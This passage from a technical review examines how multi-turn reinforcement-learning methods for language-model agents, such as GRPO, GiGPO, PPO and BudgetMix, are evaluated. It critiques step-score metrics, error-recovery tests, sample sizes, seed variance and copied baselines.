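A matched state gives both models the same task and the same history. Zhu and colleagues took half of their states from the base model's attempts and half from the attempts of a GRPO-trained copy, so that neither model had more than its share of familiar situations. In each state $s$ they sampled 16 next actions from each model and averaged the scores:

$$\bar q_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}q(s,a_i),\qquad a_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

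Testing whether training improved individual actions requires a reliable score $q$ for a single action, which few tasks offer. FrozenLake does. In this task, the agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The score is the action's optimal value, which is the discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then plays perfectly for its remaining turns. Every move has a known result, so a program can compute this value exactly.

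The other task is DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn coding task. On each of up to ten turns, the agent submits a complete program, reads the test results and can revise. The score is the unit-test pass rate, the share of tests that the new program passes.

The table gives the share of states in which the trained model had the higher average score. Both models are Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

| States | FrozenLake | Coding |
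|---|---|---|
| All matched states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an injected error | 65.7% | 67.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training mainly improves error recovery and long-horizon execution and does not improve every step. They may well be right, but each of the four percentages depends on how they scored the actions and chose the states.

### When a worse program is a better step

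The coding result also appears during training. Zhu and colleagues had each checkpoint write eight programs for each of the same 512 states from held-out tasks. As training went on, the reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of a single step fell by 0.097.

A model's unit-test pass rate can fall even if its judgement hasn't worsened. Suppose the current program passes six of ten tests. The base model patches one case and passes seven. The trained model submits a version that prints its intermediate values. The extra output makes it fail every test, but also shows that the program has been misreading the input, and the next version passes all ten. The patch scores 0.7 and the diagnostic program scores 0, although the diagnostic program led to the solution. A rewrite with the right algorithm and a formatting mistake would also score 0, below a program that handles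 seven tests as special cases.

A trainer could settle this by having one fixed model finish the task after each of the two actions and comparing the continuation pass rates. Running one continuation per action from many states would be more useful than running many continuations from a few states. With 800 states from different tasks and pass rates near one half, the average difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

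An easier check is to compare how often the two models write a fully correct program when only one turn remains. A diagnostic program has no use on the last turn, so if the trained model does worse there too, its programs really have got worse.

The 512 states all came from the base model's attempts. As the agent learns, it reaches other states, so its score on the old ones matters less. Collecting a new set of states from each checkpoint and scoring every checkpoint on every set would show whether the decline also holds in the states the trained agent reaches.

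### Perfect play after an imperfect move

FrozenLake's exact values have a different problem. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a perfect player who can still reach it in time always does. Two such positions therefore differ in value only because of the discount, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.95 per move. A position five moves from the goal is worth $0.95^5=0.77$, and one nine moves away is worth $0.95^9=0.63$.

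GRPO's outcome reward has no such discount. The agent had up to 70 turns, and reaching the goal after 40 turns of wandering earned the same reward as going there directly. The trained model may therefore have scored poorly partly because it was slow, which its training never penalised. Recomputing the values without a discount would measure how much slowness contributed. Any move that kept the goal within reach would then score 1, and only moves that led into a hole or wasted too many turns would score less.

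Assuming perfect play can also rank two moves in the wrong order. Suppose the five-move route passes four squares beside holes, and the agent has a 10% chance of stepping into the hole at each. It survives this route 66% of the time. The nine-move route is safe, so it is better for this agent, but the five-move route has the higher optimal value.

Continuation pass rates avoid this problem, but they depend on which agent continues. A fair design would take one action from the original model and one from the trained model, have each model continue from both, and report all four success rates. If the trained model's actions help only when the trained model also continues, training has improved how its actions work together, and scoring them individually will understate the improvement.

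### Ties and the choice of states

Even with a win rate of 42.8%, the trained model may have won more often than it lost, depending on the number of ties. If the two models had equal scores in 20% of the states and ties didn't count as wins, the base model would have been ahead in only 37.2%. Ties are quite likely in both tasks, since both models may pick the same move all 16 times or fail every test of a hard problem. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. But they report that the trained model's average score was slightly lower than the base model's, so a large improvement is unlikely even if there were many ties.

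They also don't give the number of matched states. Without ties, it takes about 190 independent states for 42.8% to lie two standard errors below one half, and nearly 1,000 for 46.8%. The results after errors are much easier to trust, since it takes only about 40 for 65.7% to lie two standard errors above one half. States from the same attempt are not independent, so more would be needed in practice. A table of wins, ties and losses, with the average difference and a confidence interval that accounts for having several states per task, would answer most of these questions.

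The equal mix of states reached by the trained and base models is reasonable but arbitrary. Suppose the trained model is better in 55% of the states it reaches itself and in 35% of those the base model reaches. The combined figure is 45%, which suggests a slight decline, even though the trained model has improved overall on the states it will reach in use. Reporting the two halves separately would require no new experiments.

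### Recovery from an error

Zhu and colleagues made the error states artificially. In FrozenLake, they took a random action partway through an attempt and kept the new state if it was further from the goal. In the coding task, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, altered the program, and they kept the result if it passed fewer tests. They call both methods proxies for real errors.

They then let each model finish the task from the same error states. The trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts and the base model in 38.6%. In coding, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. These figures measure success directly, so the objections to the step scores don't apply to them.

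These results don't isolate recovery, because a model that is better at finishing tasks will succeed more often from almost any state, including one that follows an error. Suppose that, without the error, the trained model would have succeeded from these FrozenLake states 70% of the time and the base model 57%. The error would then have lowered both success rates by about 19 points, and the trained model would be no better at recovering. Running the same continuations from the states just before the errors would show whether errors lower the trained model's success rate by less than the base model's. The rise in step scores from 42.8% to 65.7% does suggest an improvement specific to errors, though it compares two different sets of states.

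An injected error may also be easier to repair than a natural one. An agent can undo one random step away from the goal by taking one step back, but its own mistakes often come from a false belief that it still holds on the next turn.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models handled inserted errors much better than natural ones. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct errors inserted into multiplication problems. Their error generator could exactly reproduce 99% of Gemma 3's natural errors. After training, Gemma recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, which came from a copy trained on clean solutions. A Qwen2.5 model corrected 99% of inserted errors and 40% of natural ones. These were small models on a toy task and, unlike Zhu and colleagues'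 agents, they were trained on the inserted errors. Still, the results show that performance on inserted errors can overstate how well a model handles natural ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from an outside source.

Zhu and colleagues ran one test with natural errors, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where agents complete tasks by calling software functions. They collected 191 histories that ended in a faulty call, about half from each model, and let both models take one more action. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the base model 27.2%. If the histories are independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 24 percentage points. This is probably the paper's best evidence that training improved recovery, although correcting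 a call doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task.

A larger test could follow the design of *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Experts examined about 1,500 failed attempts, located the step that caused each failure, and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. An agent then takes over zero, one, three or five steps after the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the stronger models, completed the task 55.1% of the time when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. The injected errors in FrozenLake and coding correspond to taking over immediately, when recovery is easiest.

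Counting how often each model recovers during its own attempts is simpler but doesn't compare the models on the same errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,403 natural errors on desktop and web tasks, of which the agents resolved 725 without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three of the compared models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8% of its own. The newer model may be better at recovering, or it may make mistakes that are easier to fix. Restoring the state after each error, whichever model made it, and having both models continue from there would distinguish these explanations.

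An agent can also recover from one error and still fail the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved all the errors in an attempt, but only 18.0% when they resolved some of them, about the same as when they resolved none.

### The later part of an attempt

The trained model's actions scored lower than the base model's at the beginning of an attempt, but the gap narrowed as the attempt went on and then reversed. This fits the idea that training taught the agent to use what it had learned on earlier turns. It also fits the diagnostic explanation, since gathering information on early turns should lower the agent's test scores at first and raise them later.

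However, the mix of tasks also changes with depth. Attempts at easy tasks end early, so late states come mostly from hard tasks. The same curve would appear if training helped more on hard tasks at every turn. Plotting only tasks that have states at every depth would remove this effect.

### Pass@(K,T): success within K attempts of T turns

If training mainly helps an agent recover, the benefit should depend on having turns in which to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Pass@(K,T), a measure that Zhai, Shao and colleagues introduced in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may take at most $T$ turns. From $n$ attempts at the same turn limit, of which $c$ succeed, the estimate is

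$$\widehat{\text{Pass@}}(K,T)=1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

With two successes in 16 attempts, for example, the estimate for $K=8$ is 77%. A larger $K$ shows whether the agent can solve a task at all, and a larger $T$ shows whether more interaction helps.

The next table gives the GRPO-trained model's lead over the base model in percentage points, at $K=8$. The full budget is 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for function calling, and 10 each for coding and a set of database queries.

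| Task and model size | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | -1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | -2.1 | +9.3 | +15.8 | +19.5 |
| Coding, 4B | -4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| Coding, 8B | -11.3 | +2.9 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| Function calling, 4B | -0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| Function calling, 8B | -1.0 | +4.3 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| Database queries, 4B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |
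| Database queries, 8B | -2.8 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +8.6 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model was never ahead. Some FrozenLake and function-calling tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models scored well below the highest possible score. Every coding task can be solved with one submission, so impossible tasks can't explain the 11.3-point loss in coding.

The loss could also come from less variety among attempts, because a task counts as solved at $K=8$ if any of the eight attempts succeeds. Suppose the base model solves each of two tasks in 20% of attempts. It then has an 83% chance of solving each task at least once in eight attempts. If the trained model solves one task in 60% of attempts and never solves the other, its average success per attempt rises to 30%, but its score at $K=8$ falls to 50%. Results for $K=1$ at each turn limit would show whether single attempts got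 worse.

The agent's strategy also matters. The prompt includes the number of turns remaining, but training always gave the model the full number of turns, so it may have kept exploring when it should have submitted its best answer.

Zhai and colleagues had used the measure to test whether training lets an agent solve problems it could not solve before. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions that need two searches in sequence. With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model led by 81% to 77%. They take this lead as evidence that the trained model learned to solve problems the base model could not.

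The evidence for this is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If the two models were equally capable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because at the full budget their trained models led on every task tested as $K$ rose to 128.

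### What the likelihoods add

Zhu and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how probable each model's actions were under the other model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the base model's negative log-likelihood averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for its own. The two distributions overlap a good deal, so few of the trained model's individual actions would be unusual for the base model.

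The results for whole attempts were very different. For each successful attempt, the researchers summed the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. By the end of an attempt, the total averaged about 228 for the trained model's attempts and 26 for the base model's. They suggest that training made the agent more reliable at putting plausible actions together into a long attempt.

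That is possible, but the totals mostly show that the two models differ. Averaged over all of the trained model's attempts, the log ratio is the KL divergence from the base model, which is positive for any change, good or bad. The totals also include the agent's reasoning text, while the figures of 12.20 and 10.25 cover only its actions, so a new style of reasoning could account for much of the 228. Computing the totals from the action tokens alone would test this. Zhu and colleagues compared attempts of similar length and still found a gap of about 186, so length is not the main cause.

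The figure of 26 is higher than it could be if the base model's attempts had been drawn from its exact probabilities. In that case, the average log ratio for successful attempts could not exceed the log of the trained model's success rate divided by the base model's. Even if training had raised success from 1% to 100%, that limit would be only 4.6. The figure is probably higher because the evaluation settings favoured words a model already found probable, and a more confident model gives such words an even higher probability, so some of both totals probably reflects confidence.

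Zhai and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from searching or answering, using a version of the crossed test described earlier. Their work is a closer precedent for that test than ICA is. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points when the trained model answered from the base model's passages, and by 1.8 points when the base model answered from the trained model's passages. With about 80 questions, both gains could easily be due to chance. The test also used only passages from successful attempts, which had already been good enough for a right answer, so it was unlikely to detect a difference in searching.

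### Which step signals helped

If the outcome reward doesn't improve individual actions, credit for each step might, and in FrozenLake it did. Rewarding the agent with exact optimal values made its results vary less across turn limits, and so did GiGPO. GiGPO also raised the action scores, both in ordinary states and after errors. However, GiGPO uses the same discount as the optimal values, 0.95, so it trained the agent to take the short routes that the action scores favour.

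In function calling, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO when turns were scarce. Function calling has no exact step score, and PPO's learned critic didn't make up for the lack of one. Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score each action before the agent carried it out, but its scores weren't a reliable guide on every task either. In coding, where agents rarely reach the same state twice, GiGPO again failed to produce consistently better actions.

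The table shows success at $K=8$ with a quarter of the turns. The last row is a method that adds no step signal.

| Training | FrozenLake, 4B | FrozenLake, 8B | Function calling, 4B | Function calling, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.3% | 34.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 31.9% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 34.6% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| PPO | 38.5% | 40.4% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6% | 40.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

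GiGPO's benefit in FrozenLake almost disappears with the larger model, so even there it is less dependable than the smaller model's result suggests.

### BudgetMix: practising with fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit and leaves the reward unchanged. For each task, the trainer picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full budget. The prompt states the limit and the turns remaining, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0. All attempts in a group share one limit so that none gets a higher advantage just because it had more turns.

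BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three-quarters and 1.3 with the full budget. These averages cover GRPO, GiGPO and PPO across the four tasks and both model sizes. With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix scored higher in all 24 comparisons, so the gain at tight limits is very unlikely to be chance, even though each comparison has only one score per method.

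BudgetMix also stopped the decline in step scores, and its actions scored higher than the base model's at matched states. These results are weaker evidence of better judgement than they seem, because a tight limit penalises long routes and diagnostic programs, the same actions that receive low step scores. An agent could raise its scores by taking shorter routes and running fewer diagnostic programs, without understanding the task any better.

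A trainer could help separate the two explanations for BudgetMix's gain by telling the agent that it has the full budget and then stopping it after a quarter of the turns. If most of the gain disappears, the agent had learned to read the limit in the prompt and adjust its strategy. If the gain remains, the agent acts more efficiently whatever the limit.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares a close relative of BudgetMix with an alternative that worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and a grid world, with varying limits on turns, tokens or function calls. One method cut each attempt off at its limit, as BudgetMix does. Another let the attempt run over and then gave it a reward of 0. On average, the agent scored 7.56 points below the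 best method at each limit when trained with the cutoff, and 3.33 points below when trained with the zero reward.

Their explanation is that attempts that run past the limit still provide training data. If another attempt in the group succeeds within the limit, the update makes the late actions less likely, whereas an attempt that stops at the limit has no late actions to learn from. The extra turns take computing time, and most of the comparisons rest on one training run. But the change is small, and a trainer who uses BudgetMix could easily try it.

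The same experiments show that an agent can do better with few turns by combining function calls. With a limit of ten turns, agents trained to stay within budget made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with about one for agents trained only on task success. Combining calls is sensible when turns are scarce, but it gives the agent fewer chances to check a result before acting on it. A trainer would need to count calls and tokens as well as turns to tell whether such an agent chooses better actions or only fits more of them into each turn.

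## What a difference in success rates establishes

The evidence for nearly every method described so far is that an agent trained with one recipe completed more tasks than an agent trained with another. At most, this shows that one whole recipe worked better than the other on those tasks, with that model and that amount of computing. A recipe includes the rule for assigning credit, but also the learning rate, the prompts, the number of rollouts and any help from other models.

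A higher success rate doesn't show that the credit was correct. When Huang and colleagues shuffled their search credits at random, about a third of the gain remained. A higher rate also doesn't show that the gain would carry over to another model or task, or that individual actions improved, which has to be tested in matched states. Many papers don't provide enough evidence even for the narrow claim that one recipe beat the other.

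### The error from 500 episodes

On WebShop, Fan and colleagues raised GraphGPO's success rate from 73.8% to 75.9% by adding DM-PRM. They tested on 500 episodes. If each figure came from 500 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.738\times0.262+0.759\times0.241}{500}}\approx0.027$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.1-point gap. Reducing the margin to the size of the gap would take about 3,300 episodes per method.

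The next table gives the margin for two methods with similar success rates. Validation during training often uses 128 episodes.

| Episodes per method | Success near 50% | Near 75% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | ±12.3 points | ±10.6 | ±7.4 |
| 500 | ±6.2 | ±5.4 | ±3.7 |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.7 | ±1.9 |

Fan and colleagues had more data than this calculation assumes. They trained three agents with each method and tested all of them on the same 500 episodes, for 1,500 attempts per method. If these attempts were independent, the margin would be 3.1 points, still more than the gap. They aren't, because three attempts at an easy episode will probably all succeed.

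### Comparing the same episodes

When both agents attempt the same episodes, a trainer can compare them episode by episode. Only the episodes on which they disagree affect the difference. If the first agent alone succeeds in a share $b$ of $n$ episodes and the second alone in a share $c$, the difference is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two agents get different results on 70 of 500 episodes, with only the first succeeding on 40 of them and only the second on the other 30. The gap is 2 points and the margin of error is 3.3 points. If two agents had the WebShop success rates and their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 190 episodes, and the margin of error would be back at 5.4 points. Pairing therefore helps only if the agents tend to fail on the same episodes.

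In Fan and colleagues' ALFWorld results, GRPO with DM-PRM scored 3.7 points above GiGPO in familiar rooms. Over 1,260 attempts, only the DM-PRM agents succeeded in 117 and only the GiGPO agents in 71. Pairing reduces the margin of error from 2.5 points to 2.1, but the gap looks clear either way.

But the 1,260 attempts are three runs on the same 420 episodes, so they contain less information than 1,260 independent attempts would. Fan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole games, which keeps all attempts at one game together. Their list of comparisons whose resulting interval lies above zero includes neither this one nor DM-PRM's gain over GraphGPO on WebShop. The much larger gain over plain GRPO in familiar rooms is clearly above zero, at 23.7 points with an interval from 17.3 to 30.3.

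### Training again

Evaluating two trained agents on more episodes can show which is better, but not whether the same recipe would produce the better agent next time. Chance affects every training update, for example through the order of the tasks and the rollouts the agent samples, and measuring its effect requires repeating the training.

In the WebShop comparison, the standard deviation across training runs was 3.3 points for GraphGPO alone and 2.2 points with DM-PRM added. With three runs of each, a t-test gives a 95% interval of roughly -4 to +8.5 points for the gain. If the spread stayed the same, each method would need about 14 runs for a 2.1-point gap to be twice its standard error. Those 28 runs would take 340 to 590 hours, at 12 to 21 hours each on one of the study's faster graphics cards, compared with about 1,970 hours for the whole study.

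On ALFWorld, adding DM-PRM to GraphGPO raised the success rate in familiar rooms by 5.5 points, and the interval from resampling games lies above zero. This is good evidence that this GraphGPO agent was worse than the three DM-PRM agents. But Fan and colleagues trained GraphGPO only once on ALFWorld, so the interval is weak evidence about a second GraphGPO agent, which could easily score several points higher or lower.

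A mathematics experiment shows how a ranking can change with the training seed, the number used to initialise random choices. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) proposed Cue-GRPO in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*. The method gives more credit to rarer kinds of correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with three seeds and tested it on 90 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

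| Seed | GRPO, one attempt | Cue-GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO's success rate with one attempt was a percentage point higher than GRPO's. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that Cue-GRPO's gain with many attempts did not make it worse with few. But GRPO was slightly ahead with each of the other two seeds, and the averages over all three are 8.4% and 8.2%, so there is no clear difference with one attempt.

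With 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO led for all three seeds, which supports the method's main claim much better. But GRPO's score varied by 4.5 points between seeds, slightly more than the largest gain. GRPO with seed 42 also beat Cue-GRPO with seed 7 or 123, so comparing one run of each method could have favoured either.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. For their ablations, Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again with seed 42 and the same settings. The new model solved 37.8% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 41.7% in the main experiment. This 3.9-point difference comes partly from sampling new answers for the test, but it is larger than the 3.0 points that Cue-GRPO gained over GRPO on the same measure in the main experiment.

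### Extra rollouts

A method that restarts tasks to evaluate individual steps uses more rollouts than GRPO, and GRPO might do just as well with the same number. Jung and colleagues tested this with Budget-Matched GRPO, which collects as many extra rollouts as PROVER but gives every step in a rollout the same credit. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions | Average |
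|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| 2B, Budget-Matched GRPO | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| 2B, PROVER | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| 4B, Budget-Matched GRPO | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| 4B, PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

The extra rollouts didn't improve GRPO on average, so they don't explain PROVER's gain of about five points. The table also gives a rough idea of the noise, since the smaller model's WebShop score fell by 3.5 points with more rollouts, for no obvious reason. The three evaluation runs behind each figure don't measure variation between training runs, which could well be that large.

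Using the same number of rollouts for both methods does not equalise their training time or monetary cost. On the search questions, an update took 2.25 minutes with PROVER and 1.39 with GRPO, so GRPO could have made about 162 updates in the time PROVER needed for 100. PROVER also required a judge, which cost 4 to 11 cents per update. Someone with limited training time would need a comparison at equal hours, which could look less favourable to PROVER.

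### The learning rate

Tuning can produce a larger difference than any of the credit rules. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter agent on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as clicking, typing and choosing from a menu. The agent had already learned the tasks from supervised training, and they trained it further with GRPO at different learning rates.

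| Learning rate | Success | Change from the supervised agent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 49.1% | – |
| 0.000003 | 52.7% | +3.6 (0.0 to +10.9) |
| 0.00001 | 33.3% | -15.0 (-20.9 to -9.5) |
| 0.00002 | 0% | -49.1 (-62.7 to -36.4) |

(The last two rows pool several runs, so the changes needn't equal the differences between the success rates.)

Running a new method at the lowest of these learning rates and plain GRPO at the middle one could produce a reported gain of 19 points even if the new method had no effect. Using the same rate for both is not always fair either, because step credit changes the size and direction of the updates, so the best rate may differ between methods.

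Across 18 runs that varied the learning rate, KL penalty, seed, starting model and clipping limit, no setting reliably beat the supervised agent. Broken training code could produce this result, so Gan and colleagues ran the same code on tasks where the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. Success rose by 22 points there, so the code worked. The failure seems to come from the combination of task and agent, though the supervised agent's starting success rate of 49.1% left plenty of room for improvement.

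With 25 test seeds per task instead of 5, one setting appeared to improve the success rate. A test that treated the episodes as independent gave a p-value of 0.001, but the effect was no longer clear when the episodes were grouped by task. Across six training seeds, success averaged 49.7%, close to the supervised agent's original 49.1%.

Trying many settings makes it likely that one will look better than the others by chance. If 18 settings were equally good and each were tested on its own 55 episodes, the highest measured success rate would be, on average, about 12 percentage points above the true rate. Gan and colleagues used the same 55 episodes for every setting, which reduces this effect. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning runs, picks the settings on validation tasks, and then trains again with new seeds before the final test.

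New methods usually get more tuning than their baselines. Fan and colleagues chose DM-PRM's weight and baseline on WebShop from short pilot runs, and picked the wording of its question from four options. They ran the other methods mostly with the settings in those methods' released code. One exception is that they kept GiGPO's division by the standard deviation on WebShop, where the released code leaves it out. This may have lowered GiGPO's results, although the GiGPO paper's own test found no clear difference.

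### Copied baselines

Many papers take a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running it again. This saves a lot of computing, but published scores for the same method can differ widely. These are scores for plain GRPO on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method proposed by the paper that reports the score | GRPO's success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| DM-PRM | 66.3% |
| GiGPO | 72.8% |
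| Progress- and reliability-oriented policy optimisation | 75.8% |
| GraphGPO | 77.9% |
| SALT | 81.8% |

These scores span 15.5 points. GiGPO's published score of 86.7% would be a gain of 20.4 points over the lowest and 4.9 points over the highest.

Training luck explains some of the range, but the tests also differ. Fan and colleagues believe most published scores come from validation during training, on 128 to 512 episodes, whereas they tested the final model on a separate set of 420. The text the agent reads can also differ. In GraphGPO's code, every ALFWorld observation ends with the agent's location, the object in its hand and a list of the objects it has moved. An agent that must get this information from its last two turns has a harder task.

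Fan and colleagues ran several methods on WebShop in both codebases, and their results show how much the code affects success rates. GraphGPO's version marks the buttons on each page and lists the agent's earlier clicks. Some of the results come from a single run.

| Method | GiGPO's code | GraphGPO's code |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.1% | 65.8% |
| GiGPO | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| GraphGPO | – | 73.8% |
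| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.2% | 74.9% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 69.6% | 74.8% |

Every method run in both codebases scored 2.7 to 6.7 points higher in GraphGPO's. The main results table lists GraphGPO at 73.8% and GiGPO at 66.1%, a gap of 7.7 points. When both run in the same code, the gap is 3.2 points, so more than half of GraphGPO's apparent lead may have come from the code. DM-PRM's gain over GRPO also falls, from 13.1 to 9.1 points. The 2.1 points that DM-PRM added to GraphGPO come from runs in the same code, so this problem doesn't affect them.

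Some of the other baselines in that table are copied, including PPO's ALFWorld score, which comes from the GiGPO paper. GRPO with DM-PRM scores 35.6 points higher than that, but only 6.5 points higher than the PPO score in the SALT paper.

The remedy is to run the baseline in the same code as the new method, with the same observations and test episodes, and to report how close its score is to the published one. If its score is much lower, the trainer should find out why before crediting the new method with the difference.

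### Extra supervision

Some methods give the agent information that the baseline never receives. The clearest case is a teacher that can already do the task, where a fair comparison would give GRPO the teacher's help in another form. A judge also provides information. PROVER uses GPT-5.4-mini to read the rollouts, and DM-PRM's question for ALFWorld includes the fact that opening an unsearched place is progress.

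Jung and colleagues also tested CriticSearch, a baseline that uses the same judge as PROVER. It has GPT-5.4-mini label individual actions and turns the labels directly into credit. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CriticSearch averaged 62.3%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for PROVER, so about half of PROVER's gain over GRPO remained when the baseline had the same judge. With the smaller model, CriticSearch averaged 54.3% and PROVER 59.4%, and almost all of the gain remained.

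Another control keeps a method's procedure but removes the information it uses, as the shuffled search credits did. Cao and colleagues tried three such versions of Cue-GRPO. The scores are averages over different numbers of attempts, up to 128.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6 |
| All correct solutions get 5% more credit | 33.1 |
| Solutions grouped at random | 34.1 |
| Solutions grouped by type, average credit unchanged | 35.1 |
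| Full Cue-GRPO | 36.2 |

In single training runs, random groups achieved about 40% of the gain, and larger updates alone achieved very little. In the experiment with three seeds, plain GRPO scored between 33.9 and 35.0 on the same measure, although with more test answers per problem. Random grouping would not have looked like an improvement compared with those scores. The controls are the right ones, but each needs several training runs before its result can be trusted.

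### GRPO, GiGPO and PPO at the full budget

Independent reruns help show whether a gain holds outside the paper that first reported it. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO on four tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts with the full number of turns.

| Model and training | FrozenLake | Coding | Function calling | Database queries |
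|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base model | 61.6 | 48.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 72.4 | 59.0 | 30.2 | 46.0 |
| 4B, GiGPO | 76.5 | 58.8 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| 4B, PPO | 80.0 | 55.0 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| 8B, base model | 58.5 | 56.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| 8B, GRPO | 78.0 | 66.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| 8B, GiGPO | 71.5 | 58.7 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| 8B, PPO | 85.0 | 64.8 | 48.0 | 45.0 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO on two tasks and trailed slightly on the other two. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it trailed on all four, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. GRPO and PPO improved with model size on every task, but GiGPO's score on FrozenLake fell by 5 points. GiGPO's settings may not suit the larger model, or some of its runs may have been unlucky. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs or measure of spread for these figures, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

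These results don't contradict the original GiGPO paper, which used other tasks and measured success in single attempts. GiGPO could succeed more often per attempt and still solve fewer tasks within eight attempts if its attempts became more alike. But Jung and colleagues also found little difference on average between GiGPO and GRPO in their reruns, which include ALFWorld and WebShop. GiGPO was 1.5 points ahead with a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points behind with a 4-billion-parameter one. Fan and colleagues found a 20-point lead for GiGPO on ALFWorld. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and how well the GRPO baseline does.

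PPO's results were more consistent: at both model sizes, it beat GRPO on FrozenLake and function calling and lost to it on coding and database queries. This makes a real difference between tasks more plausible, and an average over all four would hide most of what someone training an agent needs to know. Both methods used 16 rollouts per task, but PPO also trained a critic that started as a copy of the base model, and this took considerably more memory.

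### What papers report

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment, 15 on reasoning and 27 on agents or multi-agent systems. The audit records whether each paper matches budgets and reports baselines, ablations, overhead and uncertainty. The papers aren't a random sample, so the counts don't describe the whole field. Zhang declines to rank methods across papers, which seems right given how much GRPO's score varies.

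The number of training runs per result in the studies described above ranges from ten for TRIAGE to one for State-OPD. A reported spread can come from repeated training, as for DM-PRM, or from repeated tests of one trained model, as for ECOD, and readers can only tell which from the details of the paper.

### Small models and simulated tasks

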